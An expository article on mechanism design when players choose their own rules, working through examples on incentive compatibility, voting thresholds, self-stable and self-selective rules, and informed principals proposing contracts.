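# Mechanism design with endogenous institutions: when players choose the rules of their own game

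## What does it mean for players to choose the rules of their own game?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to construct rules under which people with private information reach good outcomes. In its standard model, a designer outside the game sets the rules of, for example, an auction or a tax, and the participants then do as well as they can under them. In mechanism design with endogenous institutions, there is no outside designer. The participants themselves propose, vote on, veto, rewrite or ignore the rules, so the theorist has to work out which rules they will end up with as well as how they will behave. Examples include villagers deciding whether to drain a marsh and firms that lobby for a subsidy and then compete under it.

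Mechanism design dates from work by the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1960. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Hurwicz described a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In 1972 he also asked whether participants have any reason to send truthful messages. Most of the theory that followed looks for the best mechanism for a given goal. Decades later, in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) was still asking whether institutions could enter economic models as "variables, even as unknowns".

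### The basic terms

The rules of a game, called a *mechanism* or game form, specify what each player may do and what outcome follows from each combination of actions. *Stable Mechanisms* (Feng and Liu, 2026) represents a mechanism as a set of messages for each player and a function from messages to outcomes. A mechanism doesn't include the players' preferences, and adding them turns it into a game. In Hurwicz's example of an election, the outcome is the winner's name and the payoff is how each voter feels about it. A legislature can rewrite the mechanism directly but can change payoffs only through the mechanism, so the mechanism is what players can vote on.

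An example from Myerson's (2007) *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* illustrates the other terms. A seller and a buyer bargain over a single object, which is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. Each trader knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A player's *type* is whatever the player privately knows, so a buyer who values the object at $100 is a different type from one who values it at $20. Myerson calls the $0 seller and the $100 buyer weak, because they would trade at more prices, and the $80 seller and the $20 buyer strong.

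Suppose a mediator asks both traders for their values and recommends a sale at the price halfway between them whenever the buyer's value is higher. An honest weak seller makes $10 from a strong buyer and $50 from a weak one, for an average of $30. If the same seller claims to be strong, only the weak buyer trades, but at $90, which raises the average to $45, so the seller will lie. Rules are *incentive compatible* when each player does best by reporting their type truthfully if the others do, so the halfway plan is not incentive compatible.

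Myerson repairs the plan by giving up some trades. Under his plan, which we can call the five-sixths rule, two weak traders still trade at $50. A weak and a strong trader trade with probability 5/6, at the strong trader's value. Two strong traders never trade. A weak seller now expects $33.33 from either honesty or lying, so honesty is a best choice. The price in a sale to a strong buyer cannot exceed $20, because that buyer would refuse to pay more. This is a *participation constraint*, the condition that a player gets at least as much from accepting the rules as from refusing them.

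According to the *revelation principle*, when rules and beliefs are fixed, incentive-compatible rules under which players simply report their types can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism, even one with haggling or several rounds of offers. To see why, suppose a mediator collects the players' reported types and sends, on each player's behalf, the message that a player of that type would have sent in an equilibrium of the original mechanism. Anyone who could gain by misreporting to the mediator could have gained by sending a different message in the original mechanism, which is impossible in equilibrium. The halfway plan, for instance, has an equilibrium in which the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest. A rule of trading at $90 exactly when the buyer reports $100 has the same outcome and gives nobody a reason to lie. Myerson can therefore conclude that no institution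 would lose fewer worthwhile trades in this market than the five-sixths rule, which loses one with probability 1/12.

How good a rule looks also depends on when a player judges it. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish concepts of efficiency by when people evaluate their welfare: *ex ante*, before players learn their types, *interim*, after each has learned only their own, and *ex post*, after all types are known. Under another of Myerson's rules, the one-half rule, a weak and a strong trader trade with probability 1/2 at a price that gives the strong trader the whole gain. Ex ante, each trader expects $16.67 from the five-sixths rule and $15 from the one-half rule, so both prefer the five-sixths rule. At the interim stage, a strong trader expects nothing from the five-sixths rule and $5 from the one-half rule, so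 a strong trader prefers the one-half rule. Ex post, under either rule, a weak and a strong trader who happened not to trade can see that they missed a gain. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studies how private information interacts with when people commit to a mechanism.

Players choose rules and then act under them, so the analysis needs a solution concept for sequences of moves. In a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, everyone acts optimally at every point and updates their beliefs from observed play using Bayes' rule wherever it applies. If only weak buyers ask for a certain rule, a seller who hears the request must conclude that the buyer is weak. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018) applies the concept to a "mechanism-selection game", in which one party chooses a mechanism in each period.

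### Two stages, solved backwards

The simplest models have two stages. In the rule-selection stage, players propose rules, vote on them, accept them or refuse them. Then they play the game that the winning rules define. Theorists solve these models backward. They find the equilibrium and payoffs under each rule that might win, then treat those payoffs as the stakes of the first stage. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi, 2026) links the stages with a general function that turns the players' rule-changing acts into a new game. The function can represent unanimity, majority voting, bargaining or a regulator's decision.

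Suppose three firms can each reduce their pollution, at costs of 2, 4 and 7. Each firm that does so gives every firm, including itself, a benefit of 3. The firms know one another's costs. They must choose a subsidy s for each firm that reduces its pollution, funded by equal levies on all three. The options are 0 (the status quo), 2 and 7.

In the second stage, a firm that abates gets a benefit of 3 from its own abatement and a subsidy of s, and pays a third of that subsidy back through its levy. It also pays toward the other firms' subsidies, but it owes that money whether or not it abates. So a firm abates if its cost is at most 3 + 2s/3. This threshold is 3 with no subsidy, 4.33 with a subsidy of 2, and 7.67 with a subsidy of 7.

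| Subsidy | Who abates | Payoff of cost-2 firm | Payoff of cost-4 firm | Payoff of cost-7 firm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | cost-2 firm | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | cost-2 and cost-4 firms | 4.67 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 12 |
| 7 | all three | 7 | 5 | 2 | 14 |

With a subsidy of 2, for example, the cost-4 firm gets benefits of 6, spends 4 on abatement, receives the subsidy and pays a levy of 1.33, which leaves 2.67.

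Under majority rule, a subsidy of 7 beats either alternative by two votes to one, with the cost-7 firm against. It is also the efficient choice, since each firm's abatement is worth 9 to the group and costs at most 7. Under a unanimity requirement, the cost-7 firm vetoes the subsidy of 7, which would cut its payoff from 3 to 2, and the cost-4 firm vetoes the subsidy of 2, which would cut its payoff from 3 to 2.67, so the status quo remains. The firms, their costs and the menu are the same in both cases, but the group gets 14 under majority rule and 7 under unanimity because the rule for choosing rules is different.

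Both results depend on the details of the example. Unanimity blocks change only because of which subsidies are on the menu. A subsidy of 4 would give payoffs of 5.33, 3.33 and 3.33, and all three firms would accept it in place of no subsidy, so whoever draws up the menu has a good deal of power. The efficiency of the majority's choice is also partly luck. Suppose the highest cost were 10 instead of 7, and the subsidy of 7 were replaced with one of 11, which is enough to make everyone abate. The cost-2 and cost-4 firms would still vote for the largest subsidy and still get 7 and 5, but the third firm would get −1. The total would be 11, less than the 12 that a subsidy of 2 would yield. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, make the general point in their survey that political bargaining over rules does not guarantee efficient ones, because those with power may pick rules that favor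 themselves.

The unanimity case has a historical parallel. English villages decided to enclose open fields and drain marshland much earlier than French villages did. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says this was arguably because French villages required unanimity on such questions and English ones did not. It adds that the difference may explain part of England's faster growth in farm productivity between 1600 and 1800. England and France differed in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

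This raises the question of who chose majority rule or unanimity in the first place. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, whose scheme Greif and Kingston describe, arranged rules in levels. Operational rules govern day-to-day dealings, collective-choice rules govern the choice of operational rules, and constitutional rules govern the choice of collective-choice rules. One can add further levels until only the physical world is left. In the example, the subsidy is an operational rule and majority voting is a collective-choice rule. *Comparing Theories of Institutional Change* (Kingston and Caballero, 2008) explains that Ostrom kept the analysis manageable by studying the choice of rules at one level while temporarily holding the higher levels fixed. Nearly any model of rule choice has to do something similar, making one level of rules endogenous and taking the level above as given.

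### Selecting, accepting and enforcing

In the example, once the subsidy of 7 had won the vote, all three firms paid their levies and did the abatement they were paid for. A model can make rules endogenous solely in the sense that somebody selects them, whether that is a majority, a dictator, a regulator, or a single player with the right to make a proposal.

The rule the majority chose collapses if any firm can opt out, paying no levy and receiving no subsidy. If the cost-7 firm opts out and the other two carry on, it still benefits from their abatement and gets 6, compared with 2 inside the scheme. The cost-4 firm then gets only 2, less than the 3 it had before the vote, so it leaves too, and all three firms return to their status quo payoffs of 1, 3 and 3. Even then, the cost-7 firm is better off than if it had stayed in.

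Whether players accept a mechanism also depends on when they decide. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a mechanism for funding public goods, by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, that reaches fully efficient outcomes. Some people would rather not take part once they have learned their own type, so the mechanism works only where participation is compulsory.

Suppose that no firm can leave but nobody checks who has really abated. A firm that claims the subsidy without abating saves its cost and loses only its own benefit of 3. Cheating gains the cost-7 firm 4 and the cost-4 firm 1, whatever the others do. If both cheat, everyone pays a levy of 7 and collects a subsidy of 7, only the cost-2 firm abates, and the payoffs are again 1, 3 and 3. A fine of more than 4, imposed with certainty, would stop the cheating, but somebody must have a reason to inspect the firms and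 collect it. Hurwicz calls enforcement successful when illegal strategies are less attractive to players than legal ones. Until the fine is in place, the subsidy of 7 fails that standard, and voting for it changes very little.

Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, formalize this third sense. They start with a game tree that contains everything the players could physically do. A set of rules prunes that tree, and a player who takes a pruned branch is breaking the rules. Their main example is Thomas Reed, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who in 1890 told the clerk to count toward the quorum members who were present but silent. The House rules gave him no such power, but a majority backed him, and within weeks the House had written the practice into its rules.

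Economists have tended to study the selection and enforcement of rules separately. Greif and Kingston describe one tradition that explains where rules come from and treats enforcement as a separate cost, and another that explains why people follow rules at all by what they expect of each other. For example, Americans drive on the right because they expect other drivers to. A law requiring women to drive on the right and men on the left would be feasible, but nobody would obey it.

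### Why private information makes the problem hard

So far the three firms knew one another's costs. Suppose instead that each knows only its own. Each firm still decides whether to abate by comparing its cost with 3 + 2s/3. This comparison does not depend on the other firms' costs or actions, so nothing a firm learns about them from the vote changes its decision. Beliefs about the other firms' costs can still affect how a firm votes. The cost-4 firm opposes the subsidy of 2 because it expects the cost-7 firm not to abate. If it believed that the other firm's cost was also 4, it would expect a payoff of 5 from the subsidy and would vote in favor.

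This is a special case. In general, which rules are incentive compatible depends on what the players believe about each other, and the choice of rules changes those beliefs. In Myerson's example, the halfway plan is not incentive compatible when each trader thinks the other is weak with probability 1/2, but it is when that probability is 1/5 or less, because honesty is then a best choice. Now suppose the two traders discuss whether to use the five-sixths rule or the one-half rule after each has learned their own value. A weak buyer expects $33.33 from the five-sixths rule and $25 from the one-half rule, while a strong buyer prefers the one-half rule. If the buyer asks for the five-sixths rule, the seller can therefore infer that she is weak. A weak seller who is sure of this gets $50 by being honest under the five-sixths rule and $66.67 by claiming to be strong, so he lies, and the rule is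 no longer incentive compatible. The buyer now expects only $16.67 and would have done better to ask for the one-half rule.

One solution is to use only rules that work whatever people believe. Feng and Liu observe that when a mechanism makes honesty optimal against every possible combination of the others' types, players' behavior no longer depends on their beliefs about others. The subsidy scheme and the one-half rule both have a property of this kind. Under the one-half rule, for example, a weak seller who knows that the buyer is weak gets $50 whether he is honest or lies. But the one-half rule loses a worthwhile trade with probability 1/4, three times as often as the five-sixths rule.

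The revelation principle also needs more care here than in the standard setting. It guarantees that rules under which players report their types can reproduce an outcome, but not that players learn the same information. A shop that posts a price learns only whether each customer values the good above that price. If customers reported their valuations under the equivalent rule, the shop would learn each valuation and may then want to change the price. Feng and Liu therefore prove a version of the principle that preserves information as well as outcomes, by adding noise to the truthful reports.

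Beliefs also affect what happens if players reject a rule. *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (2022) models the status quo as a game with private information, whose outcome depends on what the players know about each other's types. So if a refusal reveals something about a player's type, it can change the payoff from refusing.

Some current models avoid the difficulty by assumption. *Meta-Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman, 2026) presents the two-stage structure in general form. Each type of each player chooses an act such as lobbying, possibly at random, and a fixed function turns everyone's acts into a new game. Each possible game has exactly one equilibrium, so each type can compute its expected payoff from each act by averaging over the other players' types and the games that might result. With finitely many types, acts and games, the paper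 proves that an equilibrium of the whole structure exists. But the proof holds beliefs at their original values in every game that might result. In the paper's example, two firms with private costs lobby for subsidies before competing on price, and under the stated conditions low-cost firms lobby at least as often as high-cost ones. Where low-cost firms lobby strictly more often, a firm that sees only its rival receive a subsidy should infer that the rival's cost is probably low and price accordingly. In the model, it prices as though it had learned nothing. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, it would revise its belief and its price, which would change the value of lobbying for the subsidy.

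## Which voting rules would a group vote to keep?

The three firms in the earlier example voted on a subsidy under a fixed voting rule. Groups also vote on voting rules, usually before they know which issues will come up. The simplest models of this choice have no private information. Everyone knows how likely each voter is to favor change, but nobody yet knows how anyone will vote on a particular issue.

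### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) consider how one person would choose the number of group members who must agree before the group can act. This person faces two costs. One is the harm from decisions that others make against their wishes. If any one resident of a town could order street repairs at the taxpayers' expense, residents would pay only a small share of the bill for their own street, so the town would spend far too much on repairs. When more residents must agree, fewer decisions go against any one of them, and under unanimity this cost falls to zero.

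The other cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the number of people who must agree. If a proposal needs only a few supporters, its backers can replace anyone who asks too much, but if it needs everyone, each person can hold out for the whole gain. Buchanan and Tullock think a large group would almost never agree unanimously. A rational person therefore chooses the number of required supporters that minimizes the sum of the two costs. According to *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, the cost of agreement is the only economic reason to accept anything less than unanimity.

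The best voting threshold depends on the activity, and this theory gives no reason to prefer a simple majority to 40% or 70%. People might want near-unanimity among neighbors before a zoning board changes the permitted use of a plot, because the change could harm them greatly. They might accept a much lower threshold for routine services. The best threshold also depends on the person, and the theory doesn't settle what happens when people want different ones.

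Suppose we ignore bargaining costs and give each voter 1 when the group's decision matches their wish and 0 otherwise. Majority rule then gives the highest expected total. The political scientist Douglas Rae conjectured this in 1969, and the result is often called the Rae–Taylor theorem, after Rae and Michael Taylor. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, credit the proofs of a general version to Badger and Curtis in 1972 and offer a very short one. However the votes turn out, siding with the larger camp satisfies more people than siding with the smaller one, so majority rule is best in every case and therefore on average.

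The proof assumes that everyone has equal stakes. If a change harms each opponent twice as much as it benefits each supporter, the group gains in total only when more than two-thirds are in favor, so a two-thirds rule does better. As Buchanan and Tullock argued, the right threshold depends on how much harm a decision can do.

### Self-stable rules

Even with equal stakes, some voters may do better under a rule other than majority rule, and they may have the votes to get it. Barbera and Jackson ask which rules would survive. In their model, n voters will decide between the status quo and a change. A voting rule is a number s, the yes votes that the change needs in order to pass. Voter i will favor the change with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. Everyone knows these probabilities when they vote on the rule, but they learn their actual preferences only later. Voter i's expected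 payoff from the rule s is simply the chance of getting their way:

Uᵢ(s) = pᵢ × Pr(at least s − 1 others favor change) + (1 − pᵢ) × Pr(at most s − 1 others favor change)

If exactly k people favor change, a voter wants it to pass when they are more likely than not to be among those k. That likelihood rises with k, so the voter's favorite requirement s is the smallest k at which it exceeds one half. The further a rule is from this favorite in either direction, the worse it is for the voter. Voters who are more likely to favor change want the same or a lower requirement.

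A voter's preferred rule depends on how her pᵢ compares with everyone else's. If all voters have the same pᵢ, they all prefer majority rule, because whatever the split turns out to be, each of them is more likely to be in the larger camp. Even a group of very conservative voters, each with a pᵢ of 0.01, would therefore prefer majority rule to a higher requirement.

A *self-stable rule* is a voting rule that no alternative can defeat in a vote held under the rule itself. Formally, s is self-stable if, for every other rule s′, fewer than s voters strictly prefer s′ to s. When all voters have the same pᵢ and n is odd, majority rule is the only self-stable rule.

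In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, no rule is self-stable. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each favor change with probability 1/2, voter 4 with probability 3/8 and voter 5 with probability 3/16. The formula gives these chances of getting one's way:

| Yes votes required | Voters 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Expected number satisfied | Result of a vote on the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
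| 1 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 25.1% | 2.38 | All five raise it to 2 |
| 2 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 46.5% | 3.11 | Voters 4 and 5 raise it to 3 |
| 3 | 67.8% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 3.47 | Voters 1, 2 and 3 lower it to 2 |
| 4 | 57.0% | 68.4% | 82.4% | 3.22 | Voters 1 to 4 lower it to 3 |
| 5 | 50.9% | 63.4% | 82.1% | 2.98 | All five lower it to 4 |

Majority rule here requires three votes, so voters 1, 2 and 3 can lower the requirement to two. Two votes are then enough to change the rule, and voters 4 and 5 use theirs to raise the requirement back to three. This cycle can repeat forever.

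The loop depends on a very small gain. Lowering the requirement from three to two improves the chances of voters 1, 2 and 3 by only 0.2 percentage points each, while it lowers voter 4's by about 11 points and voter 5's by about 25. Even a slight cost of holding the vote would stop voters 1, 2 and 3 from making the change. The definition also assumes that voters don't look ahead to the next amendment, although they can in models of repeated constitutional change. Still, the group has no self-stable rule even when the five probabilities change slightly.

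Barbera and Jackson prove that a self-stable rule always exists if the voters fall into two groups with the same pᵢ within each group. They also prove that the median of the voters' favorite rules is self-stable if it is at least a majority, because no more than half of the voters want to move in either direction. In the example, the favorites are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4, so this second condition fails because the median is 2 and a majority is 3.

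If the five voters' attitudes to change were reversed, the group would have a self-stable rule. Their probabilities of favoring change would be 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 5/8 and 13/16, their favorite requirements would be 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2 votes, and a requirement of four would be self-stable. Barbera and Jackson show that whenever a group has no self-stable rule, the group with the reversed attitudes has one, so in their sense fewer than half of all possible groups lack one.

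A group can also guarantee a self-stable rule by banning requirements below a majority. If only requirements of three, four or five votes are allowed, voters 1 to 4 all want three, and the loop disappears. There is a separate reason for such a ban, which is that if two votes out of five can pass a change, two other voters can pass its reversal.

### A separate threshold for amendments

Many constitutions make it harder to change the rules than to pass ordinary laws. Barbera and Jackson represent a constitution as a pair (s, S), where s is the number of votes needed for ordinary decisions and S is the number needed to change s. The constitution is self-stable if no alternative to s can get S votes.

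In the five-voter example, the loop ends if the group keeps majority rule for ordinary decisions but requires four votes to amend it. Voters 1, 2 and 3 still want a lower requirement, but they are one vote short. The group could also settle on two votes for ordinary decisions and three for amendments, because only voters 4 and 5 would want a change.

Majority rule with unanimity for amendments is self-stable for every group, since at least one voter doesn't want to raise the requirement from a majority and at least one doesn't want to lower it. The median favorite is also self-stable for every group, with any amendment threshold of a majority or more. But the median favorite differs from group to group, so a drafter who doesn't know the voters' probabilities can't write it into a constitution.

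Majority rule with a two-thirds amendment threshold has no such guarantee. Suppose a group has 16 members, of whom five favor change with probability 0.01 and eleven with probability 0.99. The eleven would rather require six votes for change than a majority of nine, and they have enough votes to meet the two-thirds threshold. The threshold protects majority rule if at least a third of the voters don't want to lower the requirement and at least a third don't want to raise it. Roughly, this means the probabilities must not be too lopsided.

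Barbera and Jackson's work is entirely theoretical, but they suggest testing it on the US Senate, which has often considered changing the number of votes needed to end debate. If the model is right, senators who have more often voted for change should oppose raising that number.

### Which rule chooses the rule?

An amendment threshold is also a rule that voters could amend. With a constitution of (3, 4), voters 1, 2 and 3 would like to cut the amendment threshold to three and then use it to lower the ordinary requirement. They fail only if changing the threshold also takes four votes, as Barbera and Jackson assume. California shows what can happen otherwise. Until 2000, school bonds there needed two-thirds of the vote, but a ballot initiative could change that requirement with a simple majority. That year, Proposition 39 reduced the requirement to 55%, and it passed with only 53.4% of the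 vote.

A group that chooses its voting rule needs a rule for making that choice, another rule for choosing that one, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock raised this problem in 1962 but, as Barbera and Jackson note, avoided it by concentrating on unanimous consent. Plott, in *Individual Choice of a Political-Economic Process*, argues that the question needs a context. For example, justifying a social decision is a different problem from advising someone on which rule to support.

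One response is to look for a rule that would choose itself, so that using it to vote on the rules again would give the same result. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) shows that few rules do this. A social choice function takes every voter's ranking of the options and picks one option. If voters know one another's rankings, they can work out what each function would pick and rank the functions by those outcomes. A function is *self-selective* if it picks itself when the voters use it to choose among functions.

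A group that uses the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, may vote to replace it. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives an example in which two voters rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. With four points for first place and none for last, b wins with 9 points to a's 8. Suppose the voters then use the Borda count to choose between keeping it and making the first voter a dictator. The dictator would pick a, which two of the three voters prefer to b. With only two options, the Borda count is equivalent to a majority vote, so the dictatorship wins.

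Koray's theorem concerns functions that pick themselves for every possible set of rankings and against every finite set of rivals. It assumes the function is unanimous, meaning it picks any option that everyone ranks first, and neutral, meaning the options' names don't affect its choice. With three or more options, the only such functions are dictatorships. A dictatorship picks itself because no rival can give the dictator anything better than their first choice.

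To see why other functions fail, suppose that a function picks b from a long list of options, and that voters use it to choose between itself and a rival that picks c. Voters rank the two functions exactly as they rank b and c, so the function picks itself only if it also picks b when the only options are b and c. The same argument applies to any shorter list that includes b, so removing losing options must never change the winner. This is a form of the independence condition in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, and Arrow's argument then implies that one voter is a dictator.

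This result depends mostly on the requirement that a function beat every rival for every set of rankings. Koray and Slinko object that the rivals then include rules that no society would consider. Yet even with inefficient rivals excluded, the only efficient functions that meet the requirement when there are at least three voters are dictatorships and functions that always pick the efficient option that a designated voter likes least.

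For a particular set of rankings, by contrast, several rules can each choose themselves, so self-selection can't always determine which rule to use. In another of Koray and Slinko's examples, 19 voters rank four options. The Borda count, plurality voting, a runoff and a rule that picks whichever option beats each of the others in a pairwise vote all choose different options, and each rule also chooses itself over the other three.

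Barbera and Jackson avoid Koray's result by requiring only that a self-stable rule avoid defeat as the status quo, not that it win a contest among all rules at once. Their voters also face only two options at a time, and they choose a rule before they know which option they will prefer.

Another response to the regress is to put the choice of rules inside a single larger game. Lagunoff (1992), in *Fully Endogenous Mechanism Selection on Finite Outcome Sets*, takes up the problem for a finite set of social outcomes. *Some Problems of Infinite Regress*, a 1990 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, aims to establish a "universal mechanism" in which the players' strategies include all possible procedures. Choosing a procedure is then a move in the game, so no higher level remains. This formally ends the regress, but it does not explain why the players are in that game. Muthoo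 and Shepsle's tree of everything players could physically do suggests one answer, since nobody has to choose what is physically possible.

### Voters who know they will grow older

In Barbera and Jackson's model, the same people choose the rule and later vote under it. Messner and Polborn (2004), in *Voting on majority rules*, study a population in which old voters die and young ones replace them. Reforms cost money at once and bring benefits later. Older people have less time to enjoy the benefits, or are richer and pay more of the taxes, so they are more conservative. When such a population votes on the majority that future reforms will need, it chooses a supermajority.

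Suppose there are five age groups of equal size, and people live for five periods. In each period, a reform is proposed that would take 5 from everyone alive immediately and give them 4 in each later period of their lives. From youngest to oldest, the groups' net gains are 11, 7, 3, −1 and −5, so the reform passes by three groups to two.

The groups vote on whether future reforms should need the support of four groups out of five, which would block them all. The middle group gains from today's reform but would lose 1 from the next and 5 from the one after, so it votes for the higher threshold. So does the second-youngest group, which would gain 3 from the next reform but lose 1 and 5 from the two after that, and the second-oldest, which would lose 5 from the next reform. The youngest group votes against, and the oldest has no stake. The higher threshold wins three to one, although each reform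 it blocks would have given the people alive at the time a combined gain of 15, because many of those who would gain most are not yet old enough to vote.

Messner and Polborn call the result very robust and say it holds even if age is only one of several influences on how people vote. Polborn's earlier paper, *Endogenous Majority Rules with Changing Preferences*, uses a similar model to explain why several US states require supermajorities for tax increases, and finds some empirical support.

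### How much depends on uncertainty?

Voters in the age example want a supermajority because they know that their interests will change and that new voters will arrive. They face no uncertainty, so uncertainty is not necessary for people to prefer a rule other than the one that suits them today.

Self-stability is more sensitive to it. In another of Barbera and Jackson's examples, four conservatives each favor change with probability 0.01 and six reformers each favor it with probability 0.99. Only rules requiring seven or eight votes are self-stable. Majority rule, which requires six votes, fails because the reformers would use their six votes to lower the requirement to four. Change could then pass even if one reformer unexpectedly opposed it, and each reformer's chance of getting their way would rise by nearly four percentage points.

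If those probabilities were exactly 0 and 1, no voter would switch sides. The reformers would be content with any requirement up to six, and the conservatives with any requirement of seven or more. Every requirement from five to ten, including majority rule, would then be self-stable. A 1% chance that each voter will switch sides removes four of these six rules, so when voters are nearly certain, the model's answer depends heavily on small differences in how certain they are.

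Voters might also reopen the choice of rule after they learn what they want. Barbera and Jackson argue that this would make no difference, but their argument holds only when the rule requires at least a majority to pass a change. In that case, if a change has enough support to pass, its opponents are too few to raise the requirement, and if it doesn't, its supporters are too few to lower it. But if two votes out of five are enough and exactly two people favor the change, the other three can raise the requirement to three and block it. If voters learn their preferences privately, a vote on the rule can also reveal information, which Holmstrom and Myerson's concept of a durable rule takes into account.

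Barbera and Jackson assume that voters' preferences are independent. Without this assumption, a voter who tends to oppose whatever a large bloc supports may become less likely to be among the supporters as their number grows, and may then have two separate favorite rules. Attitudes to risk don't matter in their model because there are only two possible payoffs. By contrast, in the behavioral model of *Voting as a Lottery* (Attanasi, Corazzini and Passarelli, 2016), voters who feel powerful prefer lower thresholds, while those who are averse to risk or pessimistic about the majority prefer higher ones.

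Finally, the share of members who favor a proposal tends to vary less in larger groups. If each member independently favors a proposal with probability 1/2, a group of three reaches a two-thirds majority half of the time, a group of nine about 25% of the time and a group of thirty about 5% of the time. In *Amending the Constitution*, Dixon and Holden (2009) apply a model of supermajority rules to Article V of the US Constitution, which requires two-thirds of each house of Congress to support an amendment. They conclude that even if the original threshold was optimal, it has become substantially stricter in effect as the voting bodies have grown.

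## What does a proposed rule reveal about the person who proposes it?

So far, voters have chosen a rule before knowing what they would want from it. Often, though, the person who drafts the rules already knows something that the others don't. A seller who offers a warranty, for example, knows how good the product is. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025), in *Neo-Optimum*, point out that the warranty can raise the price a buyer will pay, both because the buyer values the cover and because the buyer takes the offer as a sign of high quality.

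An *informed principal* is a player who has private information and proposes rules that other players, called agents, accept or refuse. Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, describes the principal's dilemma. To conceal her information, she must propose the same rules whatever that information is, but it may affect which rules she wants.

### Why the usual method fails

When the designer has no private information, a theorist can take beliefs as given and pick the best rule that works under them. But an informed principal's proposal can change those beliefs, as the buyer's request for the five-sixths rule did in the earlier bargaining example.

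Mylovanov and Tröger illustrate this with a job market based on Michael Spence's model. A worker's productivity θ is either 1 or 2. She knows which, but the employer knows only that it is 2 with probability b. The worker proposes a contract that sets a wage w of at most 2 and a task level e. Her payoff is w − e/θ, so a given task level lowers a high-productivity worker's payoff half as much as a low-productivity worker's. The employer's payoff is θ − w, because the tasks produce nothing for him. If he refuses the contract, there is no job and he gets 0.

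Suppose b is 3/4 and the worker proposes a wage of 1.75 with no tasks. If both types of worker would make this proposal, the employer learns nothing from it. He expects a productivity of 1.75, so he breaks even and can accept. If he thinks that only a low-productivity worker would propose it, he expects a productivity of 1 and refuses. The contract's outcome therefore depends on which types propose it, which in turn depends on the outcome they expect, so an equilibrium has to determine both together.

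We can organize the problem by listing, for each belief the employer might hold, the pairs of payoffs the two types of worker could get. If the employer is sure productivity is low, no acceptable contract gives a low-productivity worker more than 1. If he thinks it is high with probability 3/4, both types can get 1.75, and if he is sure it is high, both can get 2.

In this job market, a more favorable belief only adds possibilities, but in other settings it can also rule some out. In another of Mylovanov and Tröger's examples, a good costs its seller 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer if its quality is low, and costs 3 and is worth 4 if its quality is high. Consider a contract under which a low-quality seller sells at a price of 2, while a high-quality seller keeps the good and the buyer still pays 1. A buyer who is sure that quality is low would sign, because he expects never to pay the 1, but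 he would refuse if he thought there was any chance of high quality.

### Why everyone can propose the same rules

According to Myerson's *inscrutability principle*, any outcome that the types can reach by proposing different mechanisms, they can also reach by all proposing the same one. The theorist therefore does not have to consider every way their proposals could differ.

Suppose a low-productivity worker would propose a wage of 1 with no tasks, and a high-productivity worker would propose a wage of 2 with a task level of 1. The employer would learn the worker's productivity from her proposal and accept either contract, since he breaks even on both. Now suppose both types instead propose a menu of these two contracts, and the worker chooses one after the employer accepts the menu. A low-productivity worker gets 1 from either contract, so she is willing to pick the first. A high-productivity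 worker gets 1 from the first and 1.5 from the second, so she picks the second. The outcome is the same, but the employer learns her productivity from her choice rather than from the proposal.

Mylovanov and Tröger generalize this reasoning into a property called *composition-closedness*. It concerns collections of pairs, each consisting of a belief and the payoffs that the principal's types could get if the agents held that belief. The property holds if, whenever each type chooses the pair she likes best and the beliefs agree with these choices under Bayes' rule, the resulting payoffs are feasible at the original belief. For example, suppose one mechanism gives the first type 1 and the second type 0 when the agents are sure they face the first type, while another gives the first type 0 and the second type 2 when the agents are sure they face the second. Then a menu of the two mechanisms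 can give the first type 1 and the second type 2, whatever the agents believed at the start.

Because mechanisms are closed under composition, the theorist can ignore the details of contracts and work only with beliefs and payoffs. An ordinary signal, such as a university degree, lacks this property, since an applicant can't offer an employer a menu of degrees and choose one after she is hired. The principle is specific to a single proposer and can fail when several informed parties propose rules at once.

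In equilibrium, we can assume that the proposal reveals nothing about the principal. But she could propose something else, and the equilibrium depends on what the agents would conclude about her if she did.

### What an unexpected proposal would reveal

With the menu of two contracts, the employer breaks even on each type of worker separately, so he can accept it whatever he believes about her productivity. Myerson calls such a mechanism *safe*, meaning that it would remain incentive compatible and acceptable even if the agents learned the principal's type. The menu also wastes as little effort as possible, since a task level below 1 would tempt a low-productivity worker to take the contract with a wage of 2. Economists therefore call it the least-cost separating contract. Because a worker can always propose it, no equilibrium gives her less than 1 if her productivity is low or 1.5 if it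 is high.

The main alternative is a pooling contract, which pays both types the average productivity, 1 + b, and requires no tasks. A high-productivity worker prefers it to separation when 1 + b is more than 1.5, or b is more than 1/2. A low-productivity worker prefers it whenever b is above 0.

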